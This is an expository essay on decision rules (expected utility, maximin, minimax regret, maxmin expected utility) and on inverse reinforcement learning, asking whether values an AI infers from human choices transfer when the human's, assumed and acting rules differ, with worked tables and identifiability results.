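# Whether learned values transfer when the learner and the human use different decision rules

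## What is a decision rule, and what would it mean for values to transfer?

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options whose results are uncertain. It determines a person's choice from how much they value each possible outcome and what they believe about the world. Two people with the same values and beliefs can still choose differently if one picks the option with the best average result and the other picks the option with the best worst case.

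This complicates any attempt to infer a person's values from their choices. Economists have long done this under the name of revealed preference, and AI researchers now build systems that do it in order to act on someone's behalf. Such a system can observe choices but not values, so its designers must assume a rule that connects the two. The person may follow a different rule, and the system may use yet another when it makes its own choices. Learned values transfer when the system's behaviour still serves the person despite any mismatch between these rules.

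### Options, states and outcomes

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) explains options, states and outcomes with the example of an omelette. A cook has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg may be rotten, and the cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. These three actions are the options. There are two states of the world, one in which the egg is good and one in which it is rotten. An option and a state together produce an outcome. If the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl means no omelette and five wasted eggs, while breaking it into the saucer means a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash. In the theory, an option is a list of outcomes, one for each state.

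A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person values more. In the formulas below, $u(a,s)$ is the utility of the outcome that option $a$ brings in state $s$, and $p(s)$ is the probability of that state. Utility differs from money, since a second thousand pounds may add less utility than the first.

Almost everyone agrees that a person should reject a "dominated" option, which is one where some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. People disagree about how to choose among the remaining options. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, writes that "there is no clearly best way to choose among undominated actions", and sets out the main proposals side by side.

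### Four rules and one table

Suppose two states are equally likely and a person has three options, A, B and C. The "State 1" and "State 2" columns give each option's utility in that state, and the other columns give the quantities that the four rules compare.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Average | Worst | Largest regret | Lowest average if state 1 has probability 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
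| A | 10 | 100 | **55** | 10 | 30 | 46 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** | 60 | 40 |
| C | 25 | 80 | 52.5 | 25 | **20** | **47** |

No option dominates another, so the choice depends on the rule.

**Expected utility.** The person weights each utility by the probability of its state, adds the results and takes the option with the highest total:

$$\max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Option A ranks first with 55. The probabilities here have to express beliefs about the world, and counting the states can't supply them. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) gives the example of an investor who knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur, weights them equally, and chooses a stock. If the investor splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, and weights all four scenarios equally, a different stock ranks first.

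**Maximin.** Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, proposed looking only at the worst that each option can bring:

$$\max_a \min_s u(a,s)$$

Maximin selects B because B guarantees 40. The rule does not use probabilities, so the choice would be the same even if state 1 had one chance in a thousand. Savage thought the rule was untenable for statistics and gave the example of a person whose ladder may be defective. Buying a new ladder means losing 1 unit of utility, while using the old one means gaining 1 if it is sound and losing 10 if it is not. Someone who follows maximin throws the old ladder away however favourable its test results are, as long as the tests can err.

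**Minimax regret.** Savage's own version replaces the utility of an option with its shortfall. For each state, the person finds the best utility available in that state and subtracts what the option would bring. The rule is to make the largest of these shortfalls as small as possible:

$$\min_a \max_s \left[\max_b u(b,s) - u(a,s)\right]$$

The best available utility is 40 in state 1 and 100 in state 2. A falls short of these by 30 and 0, B by 0 and 60, and C by 15 and 20. The rule chooses C because its largest shortfall, 20, is the smallest of the three. In the ladder example, evidence does have value under this rule. Discarding a sound ladder falls short of the best option by 2, and climbing a defective one by 9. If a test errs one time in twenty, whether the ladder is sound or defective, a person who follows its result has a largest average shortfall of 0.45, compared with 2 for a person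 who always discards the ladder.

**Maxmin expected utility.** A person may have some idea of the probabilities without being able to name exact ones. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the standard treatment of this case. The person holds a set $P$ of probability distributions, works out each option's expected utility under every one of them, and judges the option by the lowest figure:

$$\max_a \min_{p \in P} \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

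If the person thinks that state 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest averages are 46 for A, 40 for B and 47 for C, so the choice is C. Narrowing the range to the single value 0.5 turns the rule into expected utility, which chooses A, while widening it to every probability from 0 to 1 turns the rule into maximin, which chooses B. Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which patterns of preference fit this formula. Their most telling axiom is that someone who is indifferent between two options never thinks a blend of them is worse than either.

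People show something like this caution. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known demonstration, Daniel Ellsberg's. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when offered $10 for drawing red, and they still prefer it when offered $10 for drawing black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both preferences, because the urn would have to hold fewer than 50 red balls and also fewer than 50 black. A set of estimates can explain them. If the share of red could be anything from 30% to 70%, the lowest average payoff for either bet is $3 on the second urn, compared with $5 on the first.

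### Why the menu matters

Under three of these rules, an option's score depends only on its own row of the table. Under minimax regret, it also depends on the other rows, because the rule compares the option's utility in each state with the best available there. If B is removed, which the minimax-regret chooser had not wanted, the best available utility in state 1 drops from 40 to 25. A's largest regret then falls from 30 to 15 while C's stays at 20, so the person switches from C to A. The effect remains if the person can toss a weighted coin between options, as Savage allowed. A minimax-regret chooser who does so picks A one time in seven when B is available and four times in seven when it is not, and picks C the rest of the time.

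Denœux also shows the reverse, where adding a sixth stock makes the investor switch from one of the existing stocks to another without buying the new one. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection early on, and Savage illustrated it with a shopper who learns that the butcher has geese and therefore asks for duck instead of chicken. Savage conceded that this would be absurd if the rule were supposed to identify the best option. He replied that nobody claimed it did, and defended it as a rule of thumb for cases where probabilities were too vague to use. He added that the behaviour looks less strange in a group, since a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck once somebody mentions goose.

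The dependence has limits. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports a set of axioms by the economist Jörg Stoye that lead to minimax regret. Under one of them, if every state has an existing option at least as good as a new one, adding the new option cannot change the decision unless the person picks it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls a condition of this sort independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. The condition doesn't cover B, because nothing else on the menu is as good in state 1.

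If a person chooses C from three options but A when the only options are A and C, an observer who assumes that the person maximises expected utility can explain both choices only with a utility function that makes A and C exactly equal. The observer will probably attribute one of the choices to error, although the person made none.

### Other meanings of "regret"

Savage disliked the word "regret" because it sounded emotional and suggested that the person eventually finds out which option was better, so he wrote "loss" instead. Loss in his sense requires no emotion or later discovery, because it is a subtraction the person does before choosing.

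The psychological idea came later, in David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982). Bell observed that people who learn that another choice would have turned out better may feel a sense of loss, and may give up money to avoid that feeling. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. In regret theory, as economists call it, the person still averages over probabilities, but the value of each outcome includes the anticipated feeling. This changes choices only if large regrets weigh more than in proportion to their size. In the table above, the average regrets are 15 for A, 30 for B and 17.5 for C, which gives the same ranking as expected utility. The two rankings always match, because an option's average regret is the average of the best available utilities, which is the same for every option, minus that option's expected utility.

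Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions bring reward, use "regret" in yet another way. They mean the average reward an agent loses by not behaving in the best possible way. Regret in this sense measures performance, and it can be high or low whatever decision rule the agent follows.

### From single choices to sequences

Most research on learning values from behaviour deals with sequences of choices, and it models them as a Markov decision process. The driving game that Singh and colleagues built gives a concrete case: a participant at a simulator follows an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. At each moment the process is in some state, here the positions and speeds of the two cars. The driver takes an action, such as braking, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on the current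 state and the action. ("State" has changed its meaning. In Savage's usage it is the unknown fact on which the outcome depends, and in a Markov decision process it is the agent's current situation, which the agent can normally see.)

A reward function $R$ scores each step, perhaps with a small gain for staying close and a large loss for a crash. A policy is a complete specification of behaviour: for every state, the probability with which the agent takes each action. Finally there is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Adding up the discounted rewards along the whole path gives the return,

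$$G = r_0 + \gamma\,r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from 0. An agent that follows expected utility looks for the policy with the highest average return.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction. The learner sees the policy, or samples of the behaviour it produces, and tries to recover the reward function. This requires a formal assumption about how a reward function gives rise to behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest model is that people act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people take better actions more often but don't always take the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{value})$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose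 better actions. With $\beta = 0.1$ and expected utility as the value, the model gives A a probability of about 50%, C about 39% and B about 11%.

The only human failing that Boltzmann rationality allows for is inconsistency. The value inside the exponential is still an average over what might happen. Maximum causal entropy, the third model in common use, also uses the average return, but adds a bonus for varied behaviour. An observer who uses any of the three therefore assumes that the human follows expected utility, with or without some noise. Singh and colleagues objected to this assumption. They modelled drivers as judging a plan by its worst average cost over a set of probability distributions, which is the maxmin expected utility calculation with costs in place of utilities.

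### Whose rule?

Three decision rules are involved when an AI learns from a person and then acts: the human's rule, which the person follows; the assumed rule, which the AI supposes the person follows; and the acting rule, which the AI then uses to choose. Manski, following a long tradition, separates descriptive theories, which predict how people decide, from prescriptive ones, which recommend how to decide. The assumed rule is descriptive and can be false. The acting rule is a prescription that the designers have adopted, and it need not match the assumed rule.

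The three can agree or differ in five ways. The table takes a person who follows maximin.

| Human's rule | Assumed rule | Acting rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Maximin | Maximin | The learner reads the person correctly and the AI chooses as the person does |
| Maximin | Maximin | Expected utility | The learner reads the person correctly and the AI chooses differently |
| Maximin | Expected utility | Expected utility | The learner misreads the person and the AI acts on the same mistaken rule |
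| Maximin | Expected utility | Maximin | The learner misreads the person, but the AI acts by the person's rule |
| Maximin | Expected utility | Minimax regret | No two rules agree |

Standard IRL methods assume that the person maximises expected utility, and the AI then maximises it too, even if the person does not average over outcomes. Suppose that the learner does not yet know the utilities in the A, B, C table and watches the person take B. Under expected utility, preferring B to A means that the sure outcome is worth at least as much as an even chance of the other two. The learner must therefore conclude that going from the 40 outcome to the 100 outcome adds no more utility than going from the 10 outcome to the 40 outcome. It actually adds twice as much, 60 against 30, but the learner has attributed to the person's values a choice that came from the person's decision rule.

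At first nobody would notice the error, because an AI that maximises this mistaken utility function also picks B from the same three options. If the probability of state 1 then falls to one in a hundred, the person, who ignores probabilities, still picks B. The AI switches to A, unless it has inferred that the best outcome is barely better than the sure one.

Assuming the correct decision rule doesn't guarantee that values will transfer either. When a maximin chooser takes B, an AI can infer that 40 is better than 25 and 10, but not how much better, which it would need to know to maximise expected utility. A correct behavioural model also doesn't generally identify a single reward function, since several can explain the same behaviour.

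### Two standards of transfer

Whether a mismatch counts as a failure depends on what the AI is for. Skalse and Abate make a related distinction between using IRL to imitate a skilled demonstrator and using it to learn what a person wants. Imitation can succeed even if the inferred preferences are not the demonstrator's real ones, but when the goal is to learn what a person wants, the accuracy of those preferences is what matters most.

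For an AI that acts on a person's behalf, there are likewise two tests. Under the choice standard, values have transferred if the AI chooses what the person would have chosen. Under the welfare standard, they have transferred if the AI's choice scores well on the person's utility function. The A, B, C table shows that the two tests can disagree. Suppose the person follows maximin, while the AI knows every utility in the table exactly and maximises expected utility. The AI takes A, which fails the choice standard because the person would have taken B, but meets the welfare standard because A brings 55 on average and B brings 40. An AI that copied the person and took B would meet the choice standard but fail the welfare standard, giving up 15 on average. If instead the person maximises expected utility and the AI follows maximin, the AI takes B and fails both tests.

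Both standards are harder to apply than they look. What the person would have chosen can depend on which options are available. Suppose an assistant acts for a minimax-regret chooser and has learned both the person's utilities and the person's rule. To save time, it removes B, which this person would never pick from the three options, and applies the person's rule to A and C. It chooses A, but the person would have chosen C from the full list.

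A deeper difficulty with the welfare standard is that calling A the better choice means weighing the two states by their probabilities, which is already what expected utility does. A convinced follower of maximin could reply that the test favours the AI's rule from the start. If state 1 occurs, A brings 10 where B would have brought 40, and the average may not console a cautious person who has lost 30. Dominance would be a neutral test, but it cannot rank A, B and C. The usual case for averaging rests on repetition. Across a hundred independent choices of this kind, A would bring about 5,500 in total and B exactly 4,000, and a run of bad luck long enough to close that gap is very unlikely. That argument is much weaker when a person faces a decision only once and one of the possible outcomes is ruinous. It is then unclear whether the AI should correct the person's caution as a mistake or respect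 it as a preference.

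## If the decision rule is known, how much of the utility function do choices reveal?

A learner may not be able to recover a person's utility function even if it knows their decision rule and can observe as many choices as it likes. How much it can recover depends on the rule. A maximin chooser may reveal only a ranking of outcomes, whereas someone who maximises expected utility also reveals how far apart those outcomes are in utility.

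### Changes that no choice detects

One way to find out what a rule hides is to alter the utility function and check whether any choice changes. Replace every utility in the table of options A, B and C with its square root. Maximin still selects B, because the lowest number in each row stays the lowest and B's remains the highest of the three. The same goes for any increasing transformation $\phi$, which is a change that keeps all the utilities in the same order:

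$$\min_s \phi(u(a,s)) = \phi\left(\min_s u(a,s)\right)$$

When each option brings one definite outcome in each state, maximin choices therefore reveal at most a ranking.

Taking square roots of the utilities moves the expected-utility choice from A to C, since the averages become about 6.6 for A, 6.3 for B and 7.0 for C. Minimax regret still selects C with the square roots, but squaring the utilities moves its choice to A, whose largest regret is then 1,500, against 3,600 for C and 8,400 for B. Both rules depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, so enough choices will reveal those sizes. They won't reveal the unit or the zero point, since doubling every utility or adding 7 to all of them doesn't change any choice. Skalse and Abate cite the standard result that, under expected utility, two utility functions give the same preferences over all probability distributions exactly when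 one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

A learner who knows that a person uses minimax regret can compare the utility gaps between outcomes without knowing any probabilities. Offered only A and B, the person compares A's shortfall of 30 in state 1 with B's shortfall of 60 in state 2 and chooses A. The learner can conclude that the gap between the 40 and 100 outcomes is larger than the gap between the 10 and 40 outcomes. Enough comparisons like this, over a fine enough range of outcomes, determine the size of every gap relative to every other. If the person maximizes expected utility instead, the learner can make the same inference only if it also knows how likely the person thinks each state is.

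Both rules have a further blind spot. They tolerate a separate constant $c_s$ in each state, as long as the scale $\alpha$ is the same throughout:

$$u'(a,s) = \alpha\,u(a,s) + c_s, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Adding 50 to every utility in state 1 raises each option's average by 25, so expected utility ranks the options as before. The best available utility in state 1 also rises by 50, so every regret stays the same. But the maximin choice moves from B to C, because the worst outcomes become 60 for A, 40 for B and 75 for C.

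Maximin choices are therefore less informative in some ways but more informative in others. Suppose a farmer is better off in a wet year than in a drought, whatever she plants. If she maximises expected utility or minimises regret, her choice of crops won't show how much better off she is, or even that she is better off. If she follows maximin, her choices depend on which year is worse and can reveal it. A learner can remove the constants by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, but the farmer's case shows that this isn't always reasonable. An AI that later applied maximin to her utilities would need those constants, which her choices don't reveal if she maximises expected utility.

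### What lotteries add

A lottery with known odds lets the learner measure the gaps between utilities directly. The learner can offer someone who maximises expected utility a choice between the outcome with utility 40 for certain and a ticket that brings the outcome with utility 100 with probability $q$ and the outcome with utility 10 otherwise, then raise $q$ until the person is indifferent. This happens at $q = \tfrac{1}{3}$, because $10 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 90 = 40$, so the learner knows that the middle outcome lies a third of the way from the worst to the best. The same procedure places every other outcome on the scale.

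It fails with a strict maximin chooser, who judges the ticket by its worst result and refuses it at any $q$ below 1. Many people, though, are less cautious about known odds than about unknown ones, as Ellsberg's urns showed. Gilboa and Schmeidler built this difference into their 1989 theory of maxmin expected utility. In their theory, an option gives a lottery in each state. The person averages over the lottery, whose odds are known, and is cautious only about which state will occur.

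By their uniqueness result, preferences that satisfy the axioms determine the utility function up to its unit and zero point, just as under expected utility. The preferences also determine the set $P$ of probability distributions, provided that the person prefers at least one option to another and that $P$ is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own boundary and every average of its members. Requiring $P$ to be convex doesn't change which choices the rule predicts, because adding averages of distributions never lowers the lowest expected utility.

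A learner could proceed in the same order. When each option gives the same lottery in every state, uncertainty about the state doesn't affect its value, so choices among such options reveal the utility function. Bets on the states then reveal $P$. If the person's probabilities for state 1 range from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet with utility 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 is worth 0.4 to them, and so is the reverse bet. Someone with a single estimate of 0.4 for state 1 would value the reverse bet at 0.6.

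If $P$ contains every distribution, the person follows maximin across states but still averages over lotteries, so the learner can recover the utility gaps. Whether the learner can recover them under maximin therefore depends on whether the person also applies maximin to lotteries.

| Rule | Change to all utilities that no choice detects | Separate constant in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | New unit and zero point | Never changes a choice |
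| Minimax regret | New unit and zero point | Never changes a choice |
| Maximin, definite outcomes | Any change that keeps the ranking | Can change choices |
| Maxmin expected utility, with lotteries | New unit and zero point | Can change choices |

The last entry follows from the formula because the average of the constants depends on the distribution. When the range is 0.4 to 0.6, adding 100 to state 1 changes the choice from C to A.

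### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Sequential tasks hide more, because a person's action depends on the immediate reward and on everything that may follow, and an observer sees only the combined effect. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, let $P_\pi$ hold the transition probabilities under the observed policy, and let $P_a$ hold those under action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when

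$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the expected return from each state when the person follows the policy. The condition therefore means that the person could not gain, from any state, by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, since the left side is then zero. A person who values nothing has no reason to avoid any behaviour, so every behaviour is consistent with valuing nothing, and further observation cannot rule it out. Amin and Singh add that a learner that reliably recognised an indifferent person would have to misjudge others, because an indifferent person may happen to act exactly like someone with strong preferences.

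Amin and Singh separate this problem, and the harmless freedom to choose a unit and zero point, from a more serious one. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in unit and zero point, so they describe the same preferences and lead to the same behaviour in every environment. The more serious problem arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, because a better experiment can remove it.

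Noise in a person's choices helps the learner. If a Boltzmann-rational person chooses among A, B and C, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options, divided by $\beta$, equals the difference in their value, which is 2.5 between A and C and 15 between A and B. A person who always took A would reveal only that A was best. Noise also lets the learner rule out a zero reward, which would fit any choices made by a perfect maximizer, because a Boltzmann-rational person with zero reward would take all three options equally often.

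### Moving reward through time and across chance

Two ways of altering a reward function leave even noisy behaviour unchanged. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described potential shaping in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$\text{new reward} = \text{old reward} + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A commuter with a discount factor of 0.9 can go straight from home to work, for a reward of 2, or stop at a café, for a reward of 3 on the way there and 0 for walking on to work. If the café has a potential of 10 and the other places have 0, shaping changes the reward for going to the café to $3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$ and the reward for leaving it for work to $-10$. The return by way of the café is still $12 - 0.9 \times 10 = 3$, so an observer cannot tell whether the commuter mildly enjoys the café or loves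 arriving there and hates leaving. In general, shaping lowers the return of every path from $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so it gives no reason to prefer a different path.

Next-state redistribution moves reward between the possible results of one action. It permits any change from a reward function $R_1$ to another, $R_2$, that preserves the action's average reward under the transition probabilities $T$:

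$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R_1(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s')]$$

Suppose the motorway gets a driver to work on time 99% of the time. One driver receives a reward of 9 from the trip whether on time or late. Another receives 10 when on time and $-90$ when late. The average is 9 for both, so they behave alike. If an outcome never occurs, its reward can be anything without affecting behaviour. This form of ambiguity exists only because the standard behavioural models average over outcomes. A driver who judged each road by its worst case would value the motorway at 9 under the first reward function and $-90$ under the second.

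Skalse and Abate prove that these two changes account for all the ambiguity in two of the standard models. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. The same holds for maximum causal entropy with a known weight on variety.

A count of equations gives the intuition. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the entropy model with rewards that depend on the state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state. Cao and colleagues show that these are the state values $v(s)$, which the learner can set however it likes. For any choice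 of $v$, exactly one reward function both produces the observed policy $\pi$ and has those values:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on variety. The terms in $v$ are potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$.

Optimal behaviour leaves much more open. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions have the same optimal actions exactly when some set of state values $\psi$ satisfies

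$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')] \le \psi(s)$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$ and for no others. The learner can pick any state values and then any penalties for the remaining actions, as long as each penalty is above zero. Even this result assumes that the person sometimes takes every action that ties for best. If the person has settled on one of several equally good actions, the learner may wrongly conclude that the others are worse.

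### Why the right rule doesn't guarantee transfer

This ambiguity does no harm while the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Potential shaping and next-state redistribution preserve the order of all policies, so an AI that maximises any of the compatible reward functions also acts optimally under the true one. Optimal behaviour identifies at least the best policies, provided that ties between equally good actions are visible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a large success under roughly these conditions. Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes for much the same kind of journeys, which improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

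Often, though, the reason for learning a person's values is to act in situations where the person has not. Rawat and Rust also describe economists who estimated what Danes want from cars when Denmark had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used the estimates to predict the effects of a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax. Reward functions that predict the same choices under the old taxes can predict different choices under the new ones.

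In the motorway example, suppose the risk of delay rises from 1% to 3% and a side road offers a guaranteed 8. The driver who doesn't mind being late still averages 9 on the motorway and stays on it, but the other now averages 7 and takes the side road. Skalse and Abate give a starker example with an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right ends up to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives $-1$ for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both give the opposite amounts for moves to the left, so the agent behaves the same way under either. If the ground stops being slippery, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

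This problem is provably general. Suppose next-state redistribution of the reward never changes the behaviour a model predicts. Then for any change in the transition probabilities, however small and even in a single state, some pair of reward functions fits the original behaviour but has different optimal policies in the new environment. Similarly, if potential shaping never changes the predicted behaviour, such a pair exists for any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next in at least one state. All three standard behavioural models predict the same behaviour under both transformations.

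To measure how bad the disagreement can get, Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC, for standardised reward comparison. Ordinary distance would mislead. Doubling a reward function moves it a long way without changing any preference, while a very small reward function lies close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. STARC first replaces each reward function $R$ with a standard version $c(R)$ that removes shaping and redistribution. It then divides by length, which removes the unit, and measures what is left. The version that Skalse and Abate use is

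$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

for reward functions that express some preference. A distance of 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance depends on the environment and discount factor. Within them, a small distance guarantees that little reward is lost by following one function instead of the other, and a large distance means that some choice of policies would lose a lot.

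The arithmetic is easier to follow for single choices, where the standard version only has to remove the zero point. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 10, 40 and 100. Subtracting their mean of 50 gives $-40$, $-10$ and 50, and dividing by the length, about 64.8, gives $-0.62$, $-0.15$ and 0.77. Utilities of 20, 80 and 200 give the same three numbers, so their distance from the original utilities is 0. The square roots of the original utilities are at a distance of about 0.07 from them, and utilities of 100, 70 and 10, which reverse the sign of every difference between outcomes, are at a distance of 1.

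After any change of the kinds described above, the reward functions that fit the original behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new setting is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. Even a tiny change can have this effect because shaping and redistribution have no size limit. Suppose the motorway's reward is 109 when the driver is on time and $-9{,}891$ when late. The average is still 9 with a 1% risk of delay, but it falls to $-1$ at 1.1%. If the rewards are instead $-91$ and 9,909, the average is also 9 at 1% but rises to 19 at 1.1%. At the higher risk, the first driver should avoid the motorway and the second should like it more than before, but a learner that had watched either of them at 1% could not tell which driver it had watched. Larger numbers would produce the same reversal from a smaller change.

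The same is true of discounting. With a potential of 1,000 at the café, going there brings 903 and leaving brings $-1{,}000$. The discounted total is 3 at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.91 it falls to $-7$ and the commuter goes straight to work.

These are worst cases, and a sensible learner would be unlikely to infer that a driver values lateness at 9,909. Skalse and Abate allow for this by considering only reward functions that are likely, for instance because they are simple. Transfer may then be possible, but the guarantee comes from the learner's prior assumptions about what people value rather than from the behaviour itself.

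### Watching the same values in several environments

If several reward functions explain a person's choices equally well in one environment, choices in another may distinguish them. Observing the driver's choices at a 3% risk of delay as well as at 1% would show whether lateness matters. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work that used several environments tried to reproduce good behaviour only in those environments, not in new tasks.

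Amin and Singh let the learner design the environments in which the person acts. If the learner can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions, and the person isn't indifferent to everything, it can recover a state-based reward function to any chosen accuracy, except for its unit and zero point. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

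So few rounds are enough because each one tests many states at once. First, the states are paired off, and the person chooses between staying in one forever and moving to its partner. A few knock-out rounds of these choices find the best and worst states. Then, in every other state at once, the person chooses between staying there forever and a gamble between the best and worst states. This works like the lottery method, except that the gamble is a random transition instead of a ticket. Each answer halves the range in which that state's reward can lie, so ten rounds narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

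Few experimenters have that much control over the environment. When the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh show that picking the most informative one at each step does as well as the best possible selection, up to logarithmic factors. They also assume the person always behaves optimally.

Under the entropy model, Cao and colleagues recover the reward function up to a constant from only two sets of observations, taken either under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. The commuter example shows how a second discount factor helps. At a discount factor of 0.9, a café potential of $X$ adds $0.9X$ to the reward for arriving and subtracts $X$ from the reward for leaving. At 0.95, a potential of $Y$ adds $0.95Y$ and subtracts $Y$. With no potential at home or work, the two altered reward functions can match only if $X$ and $Y$ are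 both zero.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in these terms: identification fails if non-trivial shaping in each environment can make the two shaped reward functions identical. In symbols, the learner needs

$$\Phi(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') = \Psi(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,\Psi(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

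to have no solutions except those in which $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are constant. These are $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns, so with two or more actions there can be enough of them. There are never enough if actions have no effect on what happens next, because any shaping in one environment then has a match in the other.

The result also requires the reward to depend only on the state and action, and to be the same in both environments. This condition fails for the driver who minds being late, because the average reward for taking the motorway falls as delays become more common. No single number for "take the motorway" fits both environments. The learner would have to model on-time and late arrivals separately, and see enough different risks of delay to distinguish their rewards.

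It is also hard to find two discount factors in one person. An experimenter might imitate them by changing the chance that a task ends after each step. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two experts who share a reward function but face different dynamics and discount rates. A shared reward function is plausible for two pilots flying the same mission, but much less plausible for two people choosing how to live.

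More recent work examines what a learner can do when it cannot meet these conditions. Rawat and Rust report that linearly independent transition matrices can guarantee transfer even if the data don't single out the true reward function. Some tasks don't need exact recovery. In the commuting example, the learner couldn't detect a constant added to every way of leaving home, however many discount factors it observed, but the constant wouldn't affect a choice unless the commuter could go back home. For interacting agents, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly seeks only a reward function that makes one agent respond to another much as the true reward function would. Even this can be impossible when the learner has seen only one fixed pair of policies.

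More data from the same environment doesn't help with this problem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But the paper's error measure discounts directions in which behaviour carries no information, and the error in those directions need not shrink at all.

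Other methods choose among the reward functions that remain. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one by a least-squares criterion. This makes the answer unique, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be the person's own reward function. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that vary over time and select the explanation with the fewest changes or the fewest features. In their gridworld tests, the recovered rewards transferred better than those from existing methods. The improvement depends on the true rewards being as simple as the method assumes.

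Economists have an older solution to this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that their standard model of sequential choice, in which people maximise reward plus random shocks of a particular shape, produces the same behaviour as the entropy model. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar removed the ambiguity from the economists' version by fixing the reward of one action in every state, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. This supplies the $n$ missing equations needed to determine the rest of the reward function. If doing nothing is actually pleasant in some states and painful in others, the recovered rewards will be wrong, and the error can't be detected from behaviour in the original environment.

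Changing the decision rule can make these remedies fail even when the learner knows the new rule. In Amin and Singh's setting, a strict maximin chooser would reject every gamble that might end in the worst state, whatever the odds. The learner would therefore get only a ranking of the states, however many rounds it ran.

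## Can behaviour alone reveal both the decision rule and the utility function?

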